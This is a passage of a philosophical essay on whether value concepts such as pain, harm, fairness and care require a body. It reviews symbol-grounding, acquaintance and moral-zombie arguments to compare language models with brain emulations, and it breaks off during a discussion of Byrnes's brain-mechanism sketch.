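# Do Human-Like Value Concepts Require a Body?

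## The claim and the terms it uses

People learn what pain, harm, fairness and care are while living in bodies that can be injured and having something to lose. These are value concepts, which people use to judge whether something is good or bad for someone. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence act on human values, want machines to apply such concepts as people do. According to one argument, a mind without a vulnerable body would misapply them in new cases, even if it handled familiar ones well. If that is right, a computer copy of a human brain would apply human values more reliably than a language model, a program that learns from written text.

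In a hypothetical case, an AI system that reviews a hospital ward's records has to decide whether a new restraint harms a patient. The restraint is a soft vest that tightens when the wearer pulls against it and loosens when he lies still. The patient is an eighty-year-old man who woke confused after surgery and keeps pulling at his drip. The vest leaves no bruise, and the man makes no complaint, because a breathing tube keeps him from speaking.

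To judge correctly, the system needs some medical facts, such as how much pressure a frail chest can take. It also needs some idea of what hours in the vest are like: an itch out of reach, a full bladder, panic in someone who does not know why he cannot sit up. It has to weigh the alternatives, since heavy sedation or a torn line may be worse. And it should notice if the staff use the vest only on patients whom nobody visits. A nurse might fill some of these gaps from memories of illness or of being pinned down. The system has no such memories, and because the vest is new, no one has written about it.

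The four value concepts can apply separately to the vest. Pain is a felt state, and the vest may cause none. Harm is a setback to someone, so the vest can harm its wearer without causing pain, just as an injection can help despite being painful. Fairness concerns how one person's treatment compares with another's, and care is attention to someone's good for that person's own sake. Correct generalization means applying such a concept to new cases as informed humans would. This standard can't settle cases on which informed humans disagree, so if experienced nurses reach different verdicts about the vest, neither verdict counts as an error.

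### Grounding, embodiment and stakes

Grounding is the connection between a word or internal symbol and the thing it is about, beyond its links to other words. The symbol grounding problem is how a machine's symbols could get such a connection. Researchers use the term "grounding" loosely, and Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five uses in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Referential grounding ties a word to its object, as "Paris" refers to the city. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to perception and bodily action. In their example, a person links "football" to kicking, the sight of a pitch and the sound of the ball. Relational grounding ties words to other words, communicative grounding is how speakers reach a shared understanding, and epistemic grounding links an expression to a store of facts. Relational grounding falls outside the definition above, and much of the dispute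 is over how much a system can achieve with relational grounding alone.

*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of embodiment, external and internal. A system has external embodiment if it has sensors and effectors, such as cameras and grippers, that interact with a physical or simulated world. It has internal embodiment if it monitors its own internal states, such as energy or damage, that must stay within limits. In animals, internal embodiment depends on interoception, the sensing of the inside of one's own body, as in hunger, heartbeat or nausea. Interoception serves homeostasis, which keeps internal states within the range the system needs to keep working. For example, when body temperature, blood sugar or water balance drifts, the drift triggers a response that reduces it.

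Stakes are consequences that can be better or worse for the system itself. Kadambi and colleagues argue that signals from inside the body differ in kind from sights and sounds because they bear directly on survival. The outside world can vary widely, they argue, but an organism's internal variables have to stay within a narrow range. This doesn't mean that every system with internal states has stakes. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low has external embodiment and a limited form of internal embodiment, but few people would say that a flat battery is bad for the vacuum cleaner.

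### How the systems learn

Engineers train a language model to predict text. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) lists web pages, books, computer code and academic papers among the usual sources of text. Further stages follow this pretraining. *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* (Wolfe) describes them for one openly documented model: fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards some outputs over others. In a common variant, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the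 rankings, and its scores guide the first model's training (*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, 2026). Human judgments about harm and fairness can therefore reach a language model both through what people have written and through how they rank its answers.

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures as input. An image encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors, a small connecting network converts those vectors into the format of word vectors, and the language model processes them as if they were tokens. Training methods differ in how much they change the language model. The experiments in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) keep the encoder and the language model fixed and train only the connecting network, so whatever the language model had learned about "pain" from text stays the same. *A failure of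 Imagination* (2026) describes a more thorough method, used for the Qwen 2.5 VL models. Their developers first trained the image encoder to match pictures with text, then trained all the parts together on questions about images, and then extended the training to long videos.

Robot-control models called vision-language-action models usually start from a vision-language model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes a typical one for handling objects, which takes in camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's proprioceptive state (the position of its joints and limbs), and outputs a short series of movements. It is trained to predict movements that closely match recorded ones. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) starts with a ready-made vision-language model and trains it on over 100,000 hours of movement recorded with handheld grippers. It then uses about 10,000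 more hours, most of them from actual robots, to adapt the model to robot bodies and spoken-style commands. Such a model has external embodiment, but its standard inputs include nothing comparable to hunger or injury.

### Meaning from word counts

All three kinds of system draw on distributional semantics, the approach that derives a word's meaning from the words that appear near it in text. In a toy example with invented numbers, someone counts how often each value word appears within a few words of "wound", "doctor", "rule" and "share" in a small sample of text.

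| | wound | doctor | rule | share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| harm | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| care | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| fairness | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Each row is a vector, and the cosine similarity of two rows measures how close their directions are. For counts, it ranges from 0, when the words share no contexts, to 1, when their counts have the same proportions. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For "pain" and "harm", the products are 56, 28, 4 and 2, which add up to 90. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is √(49 + 49 + 1 + 1) = 10 for "pain" and √(64 + 16 + 16 + 4) = 10 for "harm". Their similarity is therefore 90 / (10 × 10) = 0.90. The same calculation for "pain" and "fairness" gives 0.28.

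The counts place "pain" near "harm" and far from "fairness", though nobody told the program what any of the words mean. They also place "care" exactly as near to "pain" as "harm" is, at 0.90, because people mention both care and harm when they write about illness. Counts of this kind show which words go together, but they don't show that harm causes pain and care relieves it.

A modern language model uses much more information than the toy table does. Barolo explains that older methods gave each word a single fixed vector, whereas current models revise a word's vector using the sentence around it, so "bank" beside "river" ends up far from "bank" beside "money". The sentences "the nurse eased the pain" and "the nurse caused the pain" differ by one word, but different text tends to follow them, so a model must distinguish them to predict text well. The toy table therefore illustrates where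 the method starts, and its failure with "care" doesn't establish a limit on language models.

### Four claims that often run together

The statement that a system without a body cannot share human value concepts can mean at least four things.

1. The meaning claim: without a body, a system cannot mean anything by "pain".
2. The boundary claim: it gets the edges of the concept wrong in new cases.
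3. The caring claim: it knows the concept but does not care.
4. The data claim: it needs far more data to learn the concept.

Writers on embodiment often assert several of these claims at once. Kadambi and colleagues observe that current models interpret "heat" without ever feeling warmth, which points to the meaning claim. They also say that models need internal embodiment to generalize as people do and to behave well towards others, which combines the boundary claim with the caring claim. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support another.

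The meaning claim comes in degrees. Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a being without any senses could still think about arithmetic, logic and itself, but could have the concept "painful" only in part, by deferring to speakers who have felt pain or by grasping how pain relates to other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a stronger claim about reference, that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's internal states to be about the world. Even if Chalmers is right, a partial concept of pain might be enough to reach the correct verdict on the vest.

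The boundary claim is about verdicts, which makes it the easiest of the four to test. Researchers can give a system and a group of informed people the same unfamiliar cases and compare their answers. If the claim is right, a system without a body should do worst where written accounts are thin and bodily experience is informative, as with the vest, and better on cases like the fair division of a pension fund. Errors spread evenly across both kinds of case would suggest some other weakness.

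Psychologists' distinction between cognitive and affective empathy is useful for the caring claim. Cognitive empathy is knowing what state someone else is in, and affective empathy is having one's own state changed by theirs. A skilled torturer has a lot of cognitive empathy, since he needs to know exactly what hurts. So a system could pass every test of the boundary claim and remain indifferent to the man in the vest. The torturer is also a difficulty for those who think caring requires a body, because he has a body and is still not kind.

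The data claim is the weakest of the four. Barolo notes that language models train on more text than a person could read in several lifetimes. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, according to its developers' description, which Willison quotes on his weblog. At roughly three words to every four tokens, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 100,000 years to finish it. But this difference does not show that having a body is what lets people learn from less data. Children also have inherited brain structure and adults who correct them, and most of those trillions of tokens have nothing to do with pain or fairness. If the data claim were true and the other three false, a text-only system could still learn the right concepts, though it would need more data.

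In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists symbol grounding, embodiment, emotion and forming one's own goals as separate conditions for general intelligence, and says that progress on one does not bring progress on the others. The list is a theoretical proposal and does not establish that value concepts need any of the four.

### What "needs a body" can mean

The word "needs" is also ambiguous about time. Chalmers distinguishes the thesis that a thinker must have had senses at some point from the thesis that it must have senses, or something like sensory imagery, while thinking. He counts the bodily senses among the senses, so the same distinction applies to bodies.

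On one reading, a system must have acquired its concepts through a body but could keep using them after losing sensation. A nurse who had lost feeling throughout the body, for example, might still judge the vest from memory. A stricter reading holds that the judgement itself draws on present bodily responses, such as a tightening chest at the thought of the straps, so the system must have a body now. The most permissive reading accepts a simulated equivalent, in which software states play the same role as bodily ones. Kadambi and colleagues propose tests along these lines, in which a model has internal variables such as energy and temperature, faces stressors such as pain, and has to rest or look for food even when this conflicts with its assigned task. The permissive reading could fail if a falling number in a program only represents a need and doesn't amount to one.

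Language models complicate the idea of a bodily past because they have none of their own but learn from text written by people who do. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if a language model's states are about anything, it is because human talk about the world has left traces in the patterns of language, and training can pick up those traces. A defender of text-only systems can say that they draw on the bodily pasts of millions of writers, but a critic can answer that writers leave out what every reader already knows from having a body.

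### Emulated brains and language models

How much the argument favours brain emulation depends on these distinctions. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as it would. No one has yet emulated a human brain, so the comparison with language models is about which kind of system to trust or develop as a carrier of human values.

The boundary claim matters most to that choice. If it is true, a language model may look reliable on every familiar case and then fail on the vest, and its overseers would have little warning. The data claim gives much less reason to prefer emulation, since developers have already gathered the text. The caring claim favours emulation only to the extent that the emulated person cared about others.

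Emulation's advantage also depends on what "needs a body" means. If a bodily past is enough, an emulation of an experienced nurse has one in the nurse's memories and habits, while a language model has at best a borrowed one. If judgement requires having a body now, an emulation without one also lacks what it needs, and its developers would have to connect it to a robot. If a simulated body is enough, engineers could in principle give one to either system, and the case for emulation would depend on which is easier to equip.

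## Whether words can have meaning without senses or a body

The best-known argument for the meaning claim comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad describes a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, with explicit rules for combining them. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the tokens as being about something, as they do with figures in accounts, but the rules would work the same way if nobody did.

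Harnad builds on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room where he receives questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He follows a rulebook that tells him which characters to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Since he understands none of them, Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand them either. Any meaning the answers have comes from the people who read them.

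Harnad imagines a learner who has nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every character she looks up is defined by other characters, so she never reaches anything that isn't a character. She might just manage to learn Chinese this way as a second language, since cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks she could not learn it as a first language, and he argues that a purely symbolic machine is in much the same position.

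The argument has five steps:

1. Manipulating symbols by their shape does not give them meaning for the system that manipulates them.
2. A definition conveys a word's meaning only to someone who already understands the words in it.
3. A learner who has only definitions therefore goes round in circles.
4. So some words must get their meaning from something other than words.
5. That something is the ability to pick out things in the world through the senses and to act on them.

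The dictionary example supports the argument only as far as step 4. Step 5 is a further hypothesis, which Harnad and his coauthors state with some caution in later work on dictionaries. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) calls the sensorimotor answer almost certain, while *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) calls it probable.

Harnad also sketches how step 5 could work. A horse casts a pattern on the retina, and inner copies of such patterns let an animal tell one horse from another. To recognize something as a horse, the animal also needs a filter that keeps only the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. A neural network could learn this filter from examples and corrections. A listener who has filters for "horse" and "stripes" could then recognize a zebra at first sight after hearing it described as a horse with stripes.

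This mechanism requires external embodiment, but it would work just as well in a machine that could not be injured. If Harnad is right, his argument supports connecting language to cameras and limbs. Showing that the body must also be vulnerable requires a separate argument based on feeling or need.

### Language models as ungrounded dictionaries

In *Language writ large* (2025), written as a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad extends the argument to language models. He distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from trial and error, from indirect grounding, which comes from description. Someone stranded on an island where the only food is mushrooms can learn directly which features mark the poisonous ones by eating mushrooms and seeing what happens. A companion who already knows those features can also name them, but the description helps only a listener who already knows what words like "white"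 and "spotted" refer to.

GPT-4 has never learned a word directly, so in Harnad's view no description can ground a word for it. A person can still learn about mushrooms from it, as from a textbook, because the person supplies the grounding.

Harnad admits that GPT-4 performs much better than he would have expected and lists nine factors that might help explain it. One is that people's contact with the world limits what they say, which leaves regularities that show up only in a very large body of text. Another is that as neural networks learn categories, they represent members of the same category as more alike and members of different categories as less alike. Harnad thinks such factors narrow down what a model writes without giving its words any meaning. He calls these ideas hunches and doesn't test them in the paper.

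Harnad does not think that engineers could ground a finished language model by adding a camera, wheels and arms. He argues that grounding has to start with sensing and acting, and build up category by category. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagreed after Harnad gave a talk on the subject. According to Harnad, Bengio said that language models have another kind of understanding, and that the methods behind them extend to input from sensors. Searle is stricter than Harnad, who believes that a robot with the full human range of sensing and acting would have grounded words. As *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarizes Searle's position, cameras and microphones would bring the man in his Chinese room "just more Chinese".

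### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) present a second version of the argument, aimed at language models, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish form, the observable side of language, from meaning, which they take to be the link between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

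In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages. It then cuts the line and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well enough. But when the other islander reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

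Unlike Searle's man, the octopus gives wrong answers, but it may do so only because it has overheard so little. Two islanders' messages probably don't cover bears. If the cable had also carried a library of survival manuals, the octopus might have sent good advice without meeting a bear. Its failure may therefore not also be evidence for the boundary claim.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Bender and Koller as arguing that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes. On this view, more text wouldn't help, and the octopus could give excellent advice without meaning anything by it. The same work describes researchers as deeply divided over whether language models understand what they process.

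### Replies to the argument

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning doesn't have to start with reference. They rely on conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. For example, someone who could recognize lottery tickets on sight but knew nothing of prizes or chance would hardly have the concept of a lottery ticket. Their other premise is that training on text can reproduce many of these relations inside a model. If both premises are true, a language model has at least part of what people mean by their words, while a dictionary doesn't because it draws no inferences.

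However, the same set of relations between words may fit more than one thing, just as a map without place names could fit two islands of the same shape. More detail makes such a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. The premise that meaning comes from these relations is also more convincing for some value concepts than for others. Nobody can point to fairness, and much of what people know about it is how it relates to shares, rules and excuses. Pain is similarly connected with injury, avoidance and relief, but most people would say these connections leave out how it feels.

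Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference matters but deny that each speaker has to establish it through the senses. Their paper *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) draws on a philosophical tradition that holds that a word's reference depends partly on its history in a community. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other people in his community could. A language model's words come from text with such a history, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for them to refer.

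This reply is weakest on whether a language model belongs to the community of speakers whose words it uses. A photocopier also reproduces words that have a history, and nobody thinks it refers to anything. People who pick up an unfamiliar name normally intend to use it as others do, and it is unclear whether a language model has any such intention. Even if the reply succeeds, it gives little reassurance about the boundary claim, since Putnam could refer to elms without being able to tell them from beeches.

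Harnad's original argument is aimed only at symbolic AI, Coelho Mollo and Millière note, and Harnad himself hoped that neural networks would be part of the solution. Language models are neural networks, which compute with vectors. But if a model derives its vectors only from text, the question of what connects them to the world comes up again. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that others have also extended the problem beyond symbols.

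In their solution, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and the system's learning history has given it the function of doing so. Text can supply the information because it carries traces of its writers' contact with the world. Training on human feedback then rewards outputs for meeting standards outside the text, such as being true or harmless. So some language models could have states that refer to things in the world, even without a body. They think a body isn't sufficient either, because a robot's camera could supply information that none of the robot's internal states has the function of carrying.

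For value concepts, this account is weakest where it relies on feedback. Raters reward answers they judge harmless, and their judgments are sometimes wrong. A model trained on their ratings might therefore have a state whose function is to track what raters call harm. This makes no difference in familiar cases, but raters who have never seen the restraint vest might approve of it because it leaves no bruise, and the model would then learn their mistake.

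In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) agree with Harnad that symbols need grounding, a connection to something outside themselves, but argue that this doesn't require a body. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models already predict text very well, and that the other three do need it but can get it from a digital environment with consistent rules. They imagine an agent that browses the web, writes its own tools and works out how to earn money, while a cooperative person moves the funds and gets the agent past websites' bot checks.

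Some theories trace intelligence to an organism's need to keep itself alive. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital world could take its place. People who think value concepts require having something at stake would deny this, and Ma and Narayanan offer little to persuade them.

Its conclusion also depends heavily on its definitions. It defines embodiment as presence in physical space, so an agent acting in a simulated world doesn't count as embodied, although it would have external embodiment. The authors also exclude emotion and consciousness from intelligence, so an agent that met all four of their conditions might still have only a partial concept of pain. They say that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent.

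### Grounding a few words and defining the rest

Harnad's zebra example suggests a mixed view, in which people ground some words directly and learn the rest through definitions. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* asks how many words a learner must know by other means to learn the rest from a dictionary. To find out, researchers treat the dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word being defined, and look for the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every loop. The following toy dictionary has eight words, with invented definitions cut down to their main terms.

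| Word | Words that define it |
|---|---|
| pain | hurt |
| hurt | pain |
| same | different |
| different | same |
| share | part |
| part | share |
| harm | hurt |
| fairness | same, share |

Six of the words form three loops: "pain" and "hurt", "same" and "different", and "share" and "part". A learner has to know one word from each loop in some other way, and those three words are enough for her to learn all eight. If she knows "pain", "same" and "share", she can learn "hurt" from "pain", "harm" from "hurt", and "fairness" from "same" and "share" together. She could also start with "hurt", "different" and "part". There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such starting sets.

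Real dictionaries also have many smallest sets. Harnad estimates that each contains about 1,000 words, all from a core that makes up roughly a tenth of the dictionary. Core words tend to be more frequent, and children tend to learn them earlier. But he warns against treating any of these sets as a list of what children must learn from experience. Lexicographers write for adults, and a child needs to learn far more than the minimum through the senses.

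In the toy dictionary, the learner has to get the meaning of either "pain" or "hurt" from outside, which suggests that "pain" is one of the few words that need direct grounding. But this depends on how the lexicographer defines "hurt". If the entry were "what a wound or burn does to an animal, so that it cries out and pulls away", the two definitions would no longer be circular, and a learner could work out what "pain" means from things that a camera can record.

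The new definition would give wrong answers in some cases. A patient under anaesthetic can have a wound and feel no pain, and a migraine hurts even though there is no wound. A longer definition could cover both cases, drawing on the great deal that people have written about pain. But no definition of this sort would convey what pain feels like, so "pain" is one of the few if having the concept includes knowing the feeling. If having the concept only requires sorting cases correctly, a long enough description might be enough, though it is uncertain whether any description covers enough cases.

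"Fairness" seems a better candidate for a word that can be learned through other words. Harnad uses "unfair" as an example of a word that would be very hard to convey by mime. People can presumably learn it through either experience or language. A child may first hear "that's not fair" while looking at the smaller slice of cake, and later learn from adults that the word also applies to trials and taxes.

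But "the same share" is a poor definition of fairness. A nurse who divided her time equally among all her patients would be unfair to the sickest. A better definition has to mention needs or burdens, and the definitions of those words lead back to harm and pain. A system can count cases to find out whether staff use the vest more often on patients without visitors. But how serious that unfairness is depends on how bad the vest is to wear, so a system that misjudged the harm would also misjudge the unfairness.

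### From missing meaning to wrong verdicts

Even if Harnad is right that language models mean nothing by "harm", they could still classify new cases correctly. The man in Searle's room understands no Chinese, but if someone passed in a description of the vest in Chinese and asked whether it harmed the patient, he would send back as good an answer as an informed Chinese speaker's. Searle can't object that the man would fail on unfamiliar questions, because the thought experiment depends on his answers being as good as a speaker's.

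Meaningful words don't guarantee correct judgments either. The castaway in Harnad's example learns enough features to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones among the kinds found so far, but the next kind may look edible and be deadly. A nurse with a lifetime of bodily experience can misjudge a device unlike any she has encountered.

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models, because norms of use are enough for meaning. In *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, a posted exchange with a chatbot, Harnad answers that meaning and understanding are questions for modelling human cognition and do not concern how well a tool functions. An AI system that reviews ward records is a tool in this sense, and its overseers want to know whether its verdicts will be right.

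The argument needs a further premise to get from missing meaning to wrong verdicts, namely that some new cases depend on features a system can learn about only through senses or a body. This requires that the system cannot work out those features from its training text, human feedback or the description of the case. That condition is hard to meet, because people have described itching under a plaster cast, being strapped to a stretcher and waking confused after surgery. A system that combined such accounts might reach the right verdict on the vest. The premise holds only if the accounts together leave out something the verdict depends on.

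Ma and Narayanan state something close to the missing premise when they say that, without interaction, a program that only manipulates symbols can predict patterns but cannot generalize beyond its training. They support this by pointing out that language models perform better when they can use tools. This evidence shows that interaction helps, but not that a model will fail without it.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with their view that prediction needs no grounding. A system that could accurately predict what an informed nurse would write about the vest would give the right verdict. The two claims are compatible if predictions become unreliable far from the training text, but experiments are needed to find out how quickly that happens. The authors also think a digital environment can provide the interaction, so their premise would not show that the system needs a body.

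Harnad's hunches about why GPT-4 succeeds count against the strongest form of the premise, because they imply that text gives a model some of what people learn through their bodies. They don't indicate how much, or whether it includes what matters for pain and harm.

According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "harm" lies in how the concept is used, so a system that lacks the meaning must use the concept wrongly somewhere. Critics who use this theory to do without the missing premise would first have to find those errors because, on this theory, the absence of a body doesn't by itself show that the meaning is missing.

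## Whether value concepts need felt stakes

A robot with a camera and an arm could meet Harnad's demand for grounding even if it could not suffer. Other philosophers argue that a judge who has never been hurt, and to whom nothing matters, lacks part of what people know about pain, harm, fairness and care.

The philosopher John Haugeland gave this view its best-known slogan in 1979, when he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought understanding requires caring, so that only a reader who cares what sort of person she is can follow a story about guilt or self-respect. If so, a system that doesn't care also won't understand, and the caring claim implies the boundary claim. The programs of 1979 could barely follow any story. Current language models can explain why a character feels ashamed, so anyone who repeats the slogan today has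 to say what such an explanation lacks.

### What feeling pain could teach

One answer appeals to acquaintance, people's direct awareness of what they sense, such as the redness of an apple or the ache of a headache. Bertrand Russell held that being acquainted with a thing is a different kind of knowledge from knowing facts about it. Atiq (2021) defends a version of this idea in *Acquaintance, knowledge, and value* and applies it to pain.

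He draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she walks out and sees something red, she seems to learn something new. Similarly, a scientist who knew all about nerves, wounds and painkillers but had never been hurt would still seem to learn something from her first burn.

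The argument about value can be set out in four steps:

1. Someone who fully knows what pain is knows that it is bad for the person who has it.
2. The basic evidence that pain is bad is the felt quality itself.
3. Nobody can put that quality into words.
4. So a judge who has never felt pain lacks the basic evidence, however much it has read.

Atiq supports steps 2 and 3 by looking at how people justify their beliefs. Someone who is asked how she knows that a shirt is green can reasonably answer that she sees it is green. If she is asked how she knows that pain is bad, she has no comparable answer, and "I feel that pain is bad" sounds like a mere opinion. Psychologists call this inability to give a reason moral dumbfounding. Atiq concludes that people have evidence that pain is bad but can't state it, and that the obvious candidate for this evidence is the pain itself.

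The experiments on dumbfounding give Atiq only indirect support. They concerned conduct that isn't obviously harmful, and he knows of none that tested a belief as basic as the badness of pain. People may also struggle to defend that belief because nobody ever asks them to.

Even if steps 2 and 3 are right, a judge can have good evidence from testimony. Atiq's own example of ordinary knowledge is someone who learns from Sarah that Sam committed a hit-and-run and rightly infers that Sam committed a felony. There is far more testimony that pain is bad than there is about Sam. A system that has read millions of pleas for relief can have good evidence that pain is bad without having felt it, just as a juror can have good evidence about a crash without having seen it.

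Other views that treat acquaintance as special also allow that people can learn a great deal from testimony. In *What acquaintance teaches* (2019), Grzankowski and Tye hold that being acquainted with something gives a person knowledge of the thing rather than of a truth about it. In *Introspective Knowledge by Acquaintance*, Giustina argues that no knowledge of truths can replace knowledge by acquaintance. Atiq reports that Grzankowski and Tye also credit Mary with a belief she could express only by pointing, such as "this is what redness is like". On these views, a text about pain leaves out the feeling and perhaps one belief of that kind, but a reader can still learn what causes pain, how bad it gets, what relieves it and what people will give up to avoid it.

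Atiq also argues that part of Mary's new knowledge lasts only while she is looking at something red. Back in her room, she keeps some beliefs, a name for the shade, and the ability to recognize it. But he thinks she could have acquired equivalents of these without consciously seeing red, and he cites blindsight, in which people pick up visual information without visual experience.

If the same is true of pain, a nurse who is comfortable while she assesses the restraint vest also lacks the special knowledge. She relies on memory, imagination and trained recognition. Atiq's account gives no reason to think that recognition, at least, requires having felt pain. His argument therefore supports the meaning claim, in the partial form that Chalmers accepts, much better than the boundary claim. Philosophers also dispute whether acquaintance is knowledge. *The Normative Profile of Knowledge by Acquaintance*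 (Atiq 2026) addresses the puzzle that people form this state without evidence and outside rational control.

### From feeling pain to minding someone else's

Atiq uses acquaintance to explain kindness as well. He defines suffering as including a pain and a felt aversion to it. He considers a science-fiction case in which a woman's brain is connected to another person's so that she feels that person's own pain. She would feel the aversion too, so she would want to help. Atiq concludes that anyone indifferent to another person's suffering lacks some knowledge, namely acquaintance with what that person feels.

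One objection is that someone acquainted with everybody's experiences would also share the wishes of cruel people. Atiq replies that a wish to hurt someone would be unlikely to survive feeling that person's pain. Another objection is that she could disconnect herself from these experiences. In *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, Atiq (2025) argues that the only bearable way to keep the knowledge is to relieve the suffering. But this gives her a reason to help only if she wants to keep the knowledge, and many people in her position would rather disconnect.

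Nobody has such a connection in real life, but people do feel empathic distress, which Atiq treats as an approximation of it. In his view, people who respond to that distress by helping rather than looking away show a form of intellectual courage.

This part of Atiq's account supports only the caring claim. He accepts that people don't necessarily become concerned about suffering by reading about it, or even by learning every truth their own suffering could teach them, so remembering pain wouldn't by itself make an emulated nurse kind.

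### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human molecule for molecule and behaves the same way but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. Her moral zombies give to charity, protect vulnerable people, insult and betray, all without guilt or sympathy. She regards algorithms as partial zombies because they make some decisions people used to make, such as whom to hire, but in her view feel nothing.

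Véliz concludes that zombies are not moral agents. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason. Véliz describes sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, as the foundation of an internal "moral lab", where people imagine the effects of an act and are moved by what they imagine. For example, a person might flinch at the thought of a crushed toe. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone do not motivate anyone to act morally. For a system without feelings, she writes, values are at most items on a list with numerical weights.

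By definition, however, a zombie would give the same verdict on the vest as a nurse, so the thought experiment, like Searle's room, cannot support the boundary claim. It does support the caring claim and a claim about blame. Véliz worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the designers and managers responsible for them will escape the consequences.

Véliz has a separate argument that does concern verdicts. A programmer who wants an algorithm not to cause suffering has to give it a proxy, such as "do not make people cry". That rule fails when a child needs a vaccination. The programmer can add an exception, but Véliz expects the algorithm to fail again in a situation that no exception covers.

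This describes hand-written rules better than language models, which are trained on text about vaccination and the crying it causes. But human ratings are also a proxy, so her worry still applies when models trained on them face unfamiliar cases. Her example doesn't show that feeling would prevent such errors. Sympathy for a crying child is a reason to withhold the vaccine. Vaccination is justified by the harm measles or polio can do, which a judge can learn about from a book.

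Véliz doesn't require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labour and want to help her, although Véliz expects people to empathize more fully when their experiences are more alike. This gives testimony a large role, because much of what such a person knows about labour comes from women who have been through it.

Véliz's argument also requires a person to have felt some pain before she can extrapolate to the pain of others, much as Harnad's listener had to know horses before she could recognize a zebra. An emulated nurse would meet this requirement through her memories, but a language model would not. The argument leaves open whether a reader who doesn't meet it would misjudge which things hurt or only fail to grasp how they feel.

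### How reactions could attach to learned concepts

Véliz says that people flinch when they imagine hurting someone, but she doesn't explain how a thought produces a flinch. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022), part of a series on the safety of brain-like AI systems, sketches a possible mechanism.

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part with inborn reactions. The cortex learns a model of the world during a person's lifetime by finding patterns in sensory input. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain genetically specified circuits for reactions such as hunger and fear.

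Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, saying something about politics that implies he is stupid. The remark ought to trigger an inborn desire to be liked or admired, but genes can't specify in advance which of his neurons will come to represent Rita, politics or an implied insult. Byrnes calls this a kind of symbol grounding problem, but it differs from Harnad's. In Byrnes's version, the concept already works as part of a model of the world, and the difficulty is explaining how it triggers the right reaction.

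His solution relies on small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular inborn reaction from the current activity of the cortex. He illustrates it with a punch in the stomach:

1. A blow makes a woman cringe, and her cringe predictor learns to respond to the pattern of activity that represents "someone is punching me".
2. She later sees someone punch a man. The pattern for "someone is punching him" is different, but the two overlap.
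3. Because of the overlap, the predictor sends a weaker cringe signal to her brainstem.
4. Inborn circuits can use that signal as information about what the man is feeling, and react to it.

Suppose ten neurons are active in the first pattern and each adds 0.1 to the predicted cringe, for a total of 1. If four of them are also active in the second pattern, and its other neurons add nothing, the second pattern's predicted cringe is 0.4.

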